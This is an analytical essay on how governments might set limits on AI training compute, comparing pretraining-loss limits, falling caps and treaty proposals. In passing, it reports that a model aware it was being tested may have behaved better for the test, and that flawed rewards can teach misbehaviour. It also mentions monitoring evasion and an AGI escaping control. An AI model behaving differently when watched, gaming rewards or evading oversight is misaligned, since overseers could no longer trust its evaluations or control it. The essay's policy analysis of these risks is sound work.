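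Progress may have sped up this year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The losses are log-perplexities, so GPT-4o's 0.904 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to 2.1 tokens. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

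This does not mean algorithmic progress is now seven times as fast, because larger training runs also lower the loss, and the loss figures alone don't show how much compute each model took. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' figures, METR also noted that scores on tests of ability had not accelerated nearly as much. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

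gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use computing power that it had not yet put into larger runs. gw presents this as the explanation to beat rather than as established fact. If it is right, nobody should expect the recent speed to continue. But it would also be a real example of an overhang, in which one company's unused ideas and chips produced a sudden jump without any legal cap.

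### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a trigger for safety duties. A law based only on that threshold would miss most of this year's models from one of the leading companies.

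IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss quite capable models. He added that reliance on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

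A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised the 10²⁵ threshold. He argued that it would burden small developers and that leading models use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The burden on small developers is a fair concern, but Anthropic's figures make the comparison with leading models look outdated. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, even the tenfold reduction Anthropic supports offsets only 1.3 years of progress.

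According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. A cap at that level might therefore barely slow the leading companies. The draft treaty's cap is a hundred times lower and would stop many of their current runs, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how far below 10²⁶ FLOP the disclosed "considerably less" is.

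### Plans that rely on watching large clusters

Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, depends on this question. It calls for the United States and China to agree to pause the use of better AI software from about 2030, while monitored computing power keeps growing. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, companies could still research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

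According to the reader backslashN, the reasoning for publishing dangerous methods is that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. After the disclosure, backslashN wonders whether smaller clusters are already dangerous. Another reader, 2001zhaozhao, thinks the disclosure suggests that frontier models need less compute and that better algorithms are easier to find. This reader concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

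Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size and cost of AI models, replied under backslashN's post that whether a fixed limit works depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and methods that became available afterward cut the compute needed to about a third, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, planned for 2027, will take around 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

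Nesov's figures are guesses, but his reply is a good correction to the idea that anyone can now train a frontier model in secret. A hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s would need two years for 10²⁶ FLOP. But his answer describes only the present. The threefold improvement in his example appeared within about a year, and after a further tenfold improvement the same cluster could train a model to match Fable 5 in about ten weeks. Watching large clusters can probably still prevent secret frontier models, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters each year.

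### Methods that work best at large scale

A low cap may remain effective for longer than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. In his made-up numbers, this design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If this factor grows smoothly between those points, it is about 3.1 at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.8 at 10²².

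Companies probably measure progress in a way that hides this effect. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold improvement, even though some of that improvement exists only because the second run was larger.

To find out how much, the company could train another model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, the improvement at constant compute is 2.5 times. At that yearly rate, a hundredfold improvement takes five years instead of 3.8.

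Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while compute stays fixed. He concludes that scale-dependence makes little difference, because companies probably compare methods every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. A cap also keeps the size of training runs fixed, so his correction for scale-dependence applies to it. But the treaty's cap would force developers down to a hundredth or less of the 10²⁶ FLOP they can use today, and methods designed for large runs could lose much more of their benefit.

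*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 percent of past gains to changes of this kind. If they had no effect under a cap, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to 1.14 times, and a hundredfold improvement would take 35 years instead of 4.2. That estimate is far too optimistic for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because GPT-3 used only about a third of that amount and already benefited greatly from the transformer, which is one of these changes.

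Patel and Han found progress by a factor of 1.9 a year in very small runs, which fits the idea that progress is slower at small scale. Their result doesn't prove this, because they used only public methods and different tests from the studies that found higher rates. Researchers working under a cap would also look for methods that work well under it, which they have less reason to do now.

Forethought suggests that legal projects deliberately favour scale-dependent methods, which help only in huge training runs, so that a secret project with a few hundred chips would gain little by stealing them. Companies could also make leaks less dangerous by designing their software and chips together, so that the software would run very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware. But if a cap ended suddenly, scale-dependent methods would make the jump in ability larger. A method that gave a 1.1-fold gain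 under the cap could give a 4-fold gain as soon as larger runs became legal.

### A cap that falls every year

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap on training compute as algorithms become more efficient. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Time* magazine in 2023. The draft treaty also lets its members change the thresholds later. Scher and colleagues would at first leave such decisions to a council of only the United States and China, so that it could act quickly.

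A cap that falls to keep pace with better algorithms soon reaches ordinary hardware. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²² after 4.2 years and 10²⁰ after 8.4. At sixfold a year, it must fall to 10²⁰, two weeks' work for a gaming card, in just over five years. Governments would then have to monitor home computers or give up enforcing the cap. Methods should improve more slowly for smaller training runs, however, which would delay this.

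Governments would also need to know how fast methods are improving. If they lower the cap by a factor of three each year while methods improve by a factor of six, then after four years the cap will have fallen by a factor of 81 and methods will have improved by a factor of 1,296. A training run at the legal limit would then be 16 times as effective as when the agreement began.

Companies keep the necessary information secret, and even careful outsiders' estimates can be far off. Nesov guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the initial training of its Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶. Regular disclosure to inspectors would help, but a company would have a reason to hide a discovery if it expected the cap to be lowered in response.

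Lowering the cap also conflicts with the usual remedy for an overhang, which is to raise the cap gradually. If the cap doubles every year while algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective compute of the largest legal training run grows sixfold each year. Governments can't both hold capabilities constant and let them rise slowly, so they have to decide whether accidental AGI or an overhang worries them more.

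### Controlling research and methods

Instead of lowering the cap, governments could try to stop the research that makes it outdated. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with enforcement partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But research is much harder to detect than a data centre, and much of it needs only a few chips.

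A ban would have to cover data as well. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text produced about three times the gain of better recipes. Much of the work of improving text is collecting web pages, removing rubbish and choosing what to keep, which people also do for search engines and many other harmless purposes. It would be difficult to write a law that bans only the dangerous part.

Inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP, so they could also limit those runs to methods from before the agreement. To do so, they would have to read training code, which companies guard closely, and decide whether new code counts as a new method. They also could not restrict the methods used in smaller runs. After a hundredfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could produce the kind of model that takes 10²⁴ today.

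Plan A's rule of publishing algorithms and banning the dangerous ones has a different weakness. Forethought compares the banned methods and the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once. It might then start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improved system improves it further.

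The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without that growth. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. To deter cheating, the plan would have each country place its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return.

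From April 2027, SB 27, a California bill, would limit the percentage of compute that the largest companies can use for frontier AI research, including experiments and AI agents that do research. They would also have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. This would slow the search for better methods where AI speeds it up most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors.

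The rules would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Universities and small companies would be exempt, but they can also discover efficient methods. A percentage limit, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal, also lets the amount of research grow with a company's total compute.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

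Pretraining loss already reflects better methods. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a limit on loss still applies at the same point, while a compute cap would have to fall to a tenth of its level. The common limits Pachocki proposes, which would move only as monitoring improved, would therefore not need adjusting for every discovery.

Loss is also useful for preventing accidents because developers can forecast it before a run and measure it during pretraining. They can therefore stop before they add the abilities that come from reinforcement learning. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls loss a natural measure for such limits.

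Choosing the number would still be a guess. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. If loss kept falling at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February, the company would reach that range in about two and a half to four months. Yudkowsky commented on the published curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

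Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower and its models would seem closer to a common limit. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, but the text would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it and get a misleadingly low loss.

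Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the main limit. His strongest evidence, which 机器之心 reports in detail, comes from OpenAI's models. The scores in the table are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
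| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. o3's advantage came largely from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, by changing how quickly the model learns near the end of pretraining or by adding other training goals. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would give up little. To get a worse score on a test of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat, and an auditor could catch that cheating more easily than a manipulated loss.

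A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards training smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to misbehave. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the model with the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

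Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It is considerably weaker because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the test. OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned because it has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the AI systems used for monitoring will improve too.

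Delaying the next large model also gives companies time to improve their methods, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes in summarising Anthropic's objections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If methods improve three- to sixfold a year, they improve by 14 to 23 percent in six weeks. A loss limit would stop developers from using those gains to go past it, but they could use them all as soon as the limit moved.

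Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release. After training a new model, a company would also wait some days before using it for research, to allow time for testing. This approach covers reinforcement learning much better than a loss limit does, but many of the tests need a finished model, and an accidental AGI might escape before anyone ran them.

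Evaluators also need the company to give them access. A secret project would not report its loss or test scores, so inspectors would still have to find its chips.

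## Choosing where to set the limit

Governments have to choose a compute limit for inspectors to enforce, and they could set it too high or too low. If it is too high, someone may create an AGI that escapes control. If it is too low, people lose useful computing without becoming safer, and so many may break the rule that it protects nobody. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without adding much risk of catastrophe, but says nobody knows what limit would be too high.

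### What each mistake costs

An example with invented figures shows how the best cap depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs costs the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and every tenfold cut triples that cost because it affects more people. Suppose also that every tenfold rise above 10²⁰ FLOP adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophic accident. For a cap of 10ⁿ FLOP:

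total cost = $1 trillion × 3^(26 − n) + 0.01 × (n − 20) × cost of a catastrophe

The table gives the total in trillions of dollars for three views of how bad a catastrophe would be. The lowest figure, $100 trillion, is roughly what the world produces in a year. The highest, $10,000 trillion, is 8 billion lives at $1.25 million each, not counting future generations.

| Cap (FLOP) | Lost benefits | Chance of a catastrophe | Total if a catastrophe costs $100 trillion | Total at $1,000 trillion | Total at $10,000 trillion |
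|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 243 | 1% | 244 | 253 | 343 |
| 10²² | 81 | 2% | 83 | 101 | 281 |
| 10²³ | 27 | 3% | 30 | 57 | 327 |
| 10²⁴ | 9 | 4% | 13 | 49 | 409 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 5% | 8 | 53 | 503 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 6% | 7 | 61 | 601 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.3 | 7% | 7.3 | 70 | 700 |

The cheapest cap is 10²⁶ FLOP in the first case, 10²⁴ in the second and 10²² in the third. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore want caps that differ by a factor of 10,000. Disagreement about the danger also leads to different caps. If each tenfold rise in compute added 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe instead of 1, the cheapest cap would fall as much as if a catastrophe cost ten times more.

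Someone who gives the lowest and highest figures a 50 percent chance each should use their average, $5,050 trillion. The best cap is then 10²³, which is lower than 10²⁴, the value halfway between the best caps for the two figures. Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be is therefore a reason for some extra caution.

In the example's middle case, a cap a hundred times below the best one costs $101 trillion, while a cap a hundred times above it costs $61 trillion. The example therefore doesn't fully support the view that setting the limit too high is far worse than setting it too low. A catastrophe is much worse than losing some benefits, but it is unlikely under either cap, while the loss of benefits is certain. This result depends on the assumption that the cost of restriction triples at each step. If that cost grew more slowly, the lower cap would look better.

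### The proposed limits

Cogliati would limit each computer. MIRI's draft treaty and Miotti's earlier one from 2023 would limit training runs. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposed limits on the total compute behind an AI and the speed at which it runs. The table leaves out David Dalrymple's two thresholds because he gave no figures for them.

| Proposal | Level | What it counts | What it forbids | Stated reason |
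|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogliati, home computers | 512 KiB of memory and 10⁷ FLOP/s, with one or two floppy drives | Hardware of each machine | More powerful machines for the general public | Rewritable storage stays below 2 MiB, which is very likely safe |
| Cogliati, licensed computers | 1 GiB of memory and 10⁹ FLOP/s | Hardware of each machine, and what people run on it | More powerful machines for anyone, and AI research on these | Hard to create an AGI by accident |
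| 2023 draft treaty | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Training compute | Developing, owning or using an AI above 10²⁴; between the two levels, doing so without safeguards | Compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability |
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Training compute | Training above 10²⁴, further training of an existing model above 10²³, and unapproved training above 10²² | Nobody knows the dangerous level, so be cautious |
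| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | All compute behind an AI's output, and its running speed | Exceeding either figure | A firm backstop against runaway superintelligence |

MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run at the treaty's monitoring level of 10²² costs about $10,000, and one at Aguirre's cap costs about $1 billion.

Cogliati chose his lower limit mainly for the amount of memory it allows. He compares today's AI research to experimenting with 15,000-volt alternating current when people should be using 5-volt direct current. Under this limit, a home computer could have as much memory as a mid-range machine from 1985, but its permitted speed is much higher. A typical processor in a machine of that kind ran at 8 million clock cycles per second and needed many cycles for each floating-point operation, so it was far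 slower than the permitted 10 million operations per second.

The licensed computer is less restrictive. Cogliati notes that leading AI systems usually need at least 1 GiB of memory and trillions of operations per second, so his limit would seriously hamper most current methods. A model with 1 billion parameters would still fit in memory at four bits per parameter, and the machine could generate about one token every two seconds. But training that model on 2 trillion tokens would take 380,000 years. The hardware limit therefore protects well against training a modern language model but does little to prevent running an existing one, so the licence has to cover software as well.

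Cogliati would start closing advanced chip factories to enforce the limits. He suggests that requiring chip features to be at least 10 micrometres wide would make computers above the AGI limit expensive, and that even a 1-micrometre minimum would considerably hinder their development. The 10-micrometre rule might also rule out his own home computer. The Macintosh 512K, which he lists among the machines that are almost certainly safe, had a processor with features of about 3.5 micrometres. The same circuit would take up about eight times the area at 10 micrometres.

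The 2023 treaty has the same upper threshold as MIRI's proposal, 10²⁴ FLOP, but would affect people more. It bans owning and using models above that threshold as well as training them, whereas MIRI's lets people keep the models they have. The 2023 treaty would therefore have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. A single gaming card could reach its lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, in about four and a half months of training.

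The 2023 treaty doesn't explain why it uses these two figures, and its definition of a FLOP has a loophole. The definition counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the treaty wouldn't count most of the compute in a modern training run. MIRI's later draft closes this loophole.

### A cap above the frontier

Aguirre's training cap allows a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's. At full speed, the data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about 117 days to reach his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and would stay just below his speed limit. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, an AI running at the speed limit could do the thinking of 100,000 people.

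Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* explains in a footnote that its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time, and that a better understanding of scaling might justify a different number. The cap left every existing model legal, so it would have changed little in 2025, but it could matter soon. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would exceed the cap. Models might also reach the cap earlier than their own training totals suggest, because Aguirre counts the compute used to produce any AI-written training data.

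A cap this high offers little protection against an accidental AGI. Aguirre thinks it can probably stop a runaway to superintelligence, but he thinks a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low. For AGI he relies mainly on liability and licensing. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. They would be exempt if they showed that their system lacks one of those three properties, that it is safe and controllable, or that it uses no more than a tenth of the compute the cap allows.

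Liability gives a company a good reason to check for dangers it can foresee, but less reason to look for an AGI it doesn't expect. It is also useless if a disaster kills everyone who could sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks and wants regulators to approve safety plans before anyone trains an AI with all three properties. But the developer would still have to predict that its model will have them. The cap applies without that prediction, but it is initially set so high that a developer could create an AGI using much less compute than it allows.

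The starting cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was little more than a round figure above the existing models, but the rules for changing it are stricter. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would have an international agency lower the cap if better algorithms made that necessary. The agency could raise it only when that was safe, which seems to mean something like provable safety guarantees. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI, so the cap would probably stay at or below its starting level for a long time.

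### MIRI's reasons for 10²⁴

MIRI gives the fullest public explanation of a proposed cap. Its starting point is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other seriously dangerous AI. This uncertainty is a reason to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be, because it would also be compatible with a cap of 10²³ or 10²⁵.

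Scaling laws, the best-known forecasting method, don't fill the gap. They predict a model's loss, which has no practical meaning until someone connects it to what the model can do. Researchers can link loss to test scores, but they would also have to show that the tests resemble real work. The predictions also depend on algorithms and data staying the same, but both are improving quickly.

MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped progress in methods and data. If so, governments would have the least information when setting their first limit and could set later ones more carefully. That favours starting low and raising the cap once the evidence is better. However, a very low cap may prohibit the experiments that would provide that evidence.

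The next reason is that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. When MIRI wrote its explanation, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had announced that it planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Automated AI research particularly worries MIRI because, if it spread widely, inspectors would find it much harder to enforce a ban on research.

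This reason has since become stronger. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Kaplan also writes that people are so unsure about alignment that they must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

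MIRI then argues for caution, using its comparison with a driver who should brake hard in fog near a cliff. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI, which is roughly what many experts estimate, is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a persuasive argument for having a cap, but it is less useful for choosing the level, because nobody knows how much each tenfold cut in the cap would reduce the risk.

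These are MIRI's main reasons, and they support a limit well below the frontier but not 10²⁴ FLOP in particular. MIRI says it isn't committed to the exact figures and admits that 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble. Its monitoring level is also a gamble, because it assumes that secret research won't make 10²² FLOP enough for a superintelligence. Inspectors would allow only older algorithms in the runs they monitor, but they wouldn't see the code used in smaller runs.

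MIRI also considers the time countries would need to adopt a treaty, and imagines a delay of one or two years. If methods become three to six times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of that delay would achieve as much as a run of between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the methods available at the start. The upper figure is nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. More than a year has passed since MIRI published the draft, and no government has adopted it, so some of the safety margin is already gone.

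A higher limit would be easier to monitor. MIRI notes that inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than 1,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁴. It gave this consideration little weight, although it admits that inspectors probably can't reliably track clusters as small as 16 H100s.

Finally, the rules should be hard for hobbyists and ordinary users to break by mistake. A monitoring level of 10²² FLOP prevents this in nearly all cases, because a gaming card would take about four years to do that much computation. This is a clear improvement on the 10²¹ FLOP in the 2023 treaty.

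The right limit also depends on its purpose. MIRI points out that someone worried about unemployment might want to stop any model from surpassing today's best, because even a small improvement could eliminate many jobs. MIRI's aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. The dangerous level may be well above today's frontier, but nobody knows how far, so MIRI recommends keeping new models below the frontier. People who mainly fear an accidental AGI have reason to set the limit even lower, since AGI would probably come before superintelligence.

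### Why the law uses higher numbers

Commenting on MIRI's explanation, a reader warned that policymakers might dismiss a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as extreme because existing laws don't treat such models as advanced. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds more for political feasibility than on the basis of safety analysis. MIRI replied that it had focused on the safety analysis.

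The comparison is a little misleading, because the laws' thresholds trigger obligations for developers, while MIRI proposes a cap. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP may pose a "systemic risk", so its developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents. That total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

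A trigger should normally be lower than a cap, because scrutiny burdens a developer much less than a ban and inspectors need some warning before a run reaches the dangerous level. MIRI would start monitoring at a hundredth of its cap. Aguirre would require developers to report from 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a hundredth of his cap. Applying the same ratio to the thresholds in European and Californian law would give caps of 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, respectively.

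If MIRI's cap is right, governments' own triggers are much too high. A developer in California could currently use almost a hundred times as much compute as MIRI would ever allow without reaching the level at which SB 53 applies. Aguirre's cap fits the existing laws much better, but only because he set it above the compute used for models that already existed.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the earliest date for the European Commission to enforce them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The reader mentioned signs of retreat, including the EU's plans to simplify its rules and an order by President Trump that undermined SB 53. The reader thought this might help MIRI's case, because people who see regulators doubting their own thresholds may prefer a stricter halt while the regulators work out what to do.

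As of December 2026, much of the American debate is about whether 10²⁶ is too high even for a trigger. Most of this year's Claude models fall below it, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ for large developers. California's SB 27, which Lifland and colleagues support, would also use 10²⁵ as a trigger rather than a cap.

Mistakes in a trigger are also easier to correct than mistakes in a cap. If a government sets a trigger too low, some developers do unnecessary paperwork until it changes the rule. If it sets one too high, it may miss a dangerous model, but it can still examine the developer's other models and lower the trigger. If it sets a cap too high, a developer could build AGI by accident, and the government might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

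### A number that people can enforce

An unenforceable limit may do harm without making anyone safer. This is the best argument for setting the cap higher than the danger alone would justify, and it is why a reader of MIRI's explanation wanted plans that don't depend on stopping every run of 10²⁰ FLOP.

Evasion can change which cap is best in the worked example. If a catastrophe costs $10,000 trillion, the best cap without evasion is 10²² FLOP, with a total cost of $281 trillion. If there is a 50 percent chance that somebody evades that cap with a hidden cluster and trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2 to 3 percent and the total cost rises to $381 trillion. A cap of 10²³ FLOP that everyone obeys is then the better choice, with a total cost of $327 trillion.

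The argument is weaker for accidents than for deliberate attempts to build a dangerous AI. A company that doesn't know its next model would be an AGI will usually obey a cap even if inspectors couldn't detect a violation, because it has a reputation and a business to lose. A low cap with imperfect enforcement could therefore prevent many accidents. But the people who ignored it might be the least careful, and they would have good reason to keep any strange behaviour by their models secret.

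Enforcement also depends on where inspectors can intervene. Aguirre notes that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Under his plan, chips in fast clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more would need a remote authority's permission to keep working. The authority could see how much computation the chips had done without seeing the data or the model. This would affect only a few large companies, but it wouldn't cover the smaller clusters that matter for a cap of 10²⁴.

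Aguirre expects a compute limit to become harder to enforce over time. As chips improve, smaller clusters and eventually single chips will reach the same speed limit, so the limit will affect more owners and raise more privacy objections. He also accepts that better algorithms may require a lower limit or make compute largely irrelevant.

Cogliati would control production, which could in principle enforce a very low limit. Without new chips, the supply of powerful computers would shrink as old ones broke. But people already own enormous numbers of computers far above his limits and would have strong reasons to keep them working. He says that any path that avoids the risk of an accidental AGI will be very hard to achieve, partly because people would have to give up programs they already use.

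The best limit may also differ between a treaty and a national law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A country that adopts a very low cap by itself loses nearly as many benefits as it would under a shared cap, but removes only part of the danger. If other large countries adopt the same cap, each gets much more safety for the same sacrifice. A high national limit and a lower international one can therefore both be reasonable.

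### What people would give up

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to bans on advanced AI because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its statement was about a bill in the US Congress, but the objection applies to any cap that stops developers from improving their models.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI. They also list costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some new ways for authoritarian governments to gain power. They still think the agreement is worth pursuing because they believe racing towards superintelligence poses even greater risks.

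People would lose less under MIRI's cap than they might expect from the number, because existing models would stay legal. The treaty also allows for exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A hospital could keep its current AI and might get permission for a larger specialised model, but it wouldn't get the more capable general model that would otherwise have come out the following year.

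A model granted an exception for medical research might need broad knowledge of biology, chemistry and programming, and so begin to resemble the general AI that the cap is meant to prevent. Before training began, inspectors would have to judge how general the model would become. Exceptions are safer for narrow uses, such as recognising tumours in scans, than for systems that plan and carry out research.

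Cogliati's limits would take away much more. They would stop almost all current AI, along with modern phones, web browsers and a lot of scientific computing. In the worked example's terms, these losses would be so large that his limits make sense only to someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely under any higher cap, or who counts the loss of all future generations.

### A ban without a compute figure

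*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the Sanders and Casar bill that ITIF criticised, defines superintelligence by what an AI can do and gives no compute figure. The definition includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Despite its name, the bill would therefore ban what most people call AGI.

The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason, one is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

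A list of traits avoids some weaknesses of a compute cap. The list doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, and it covers small, efficient models as well as large ones. Regulators wouldn't have to guess how many FLOP an AGI needs, but they would have to decide when a model counts as deceptive or when it "greatly" speeds up research. *Reason* argues that the bill would already outlaw leading models, since its sponsors say today's AI can automate research and hack into computers.

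The main problem with accidental AGI is that a developer can't be sure before training a model which traits it will have. This is partly why MIRI prefers a compute limit, which a developer is less likely to cross by mistake. Under the bill, a company might discover that it had broken the law only when it tested the finished model. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These penalties would make companies more careful before a risky run, but might also discourage them from looking for a banned trait afterwards, or from telling anyone if they found one.

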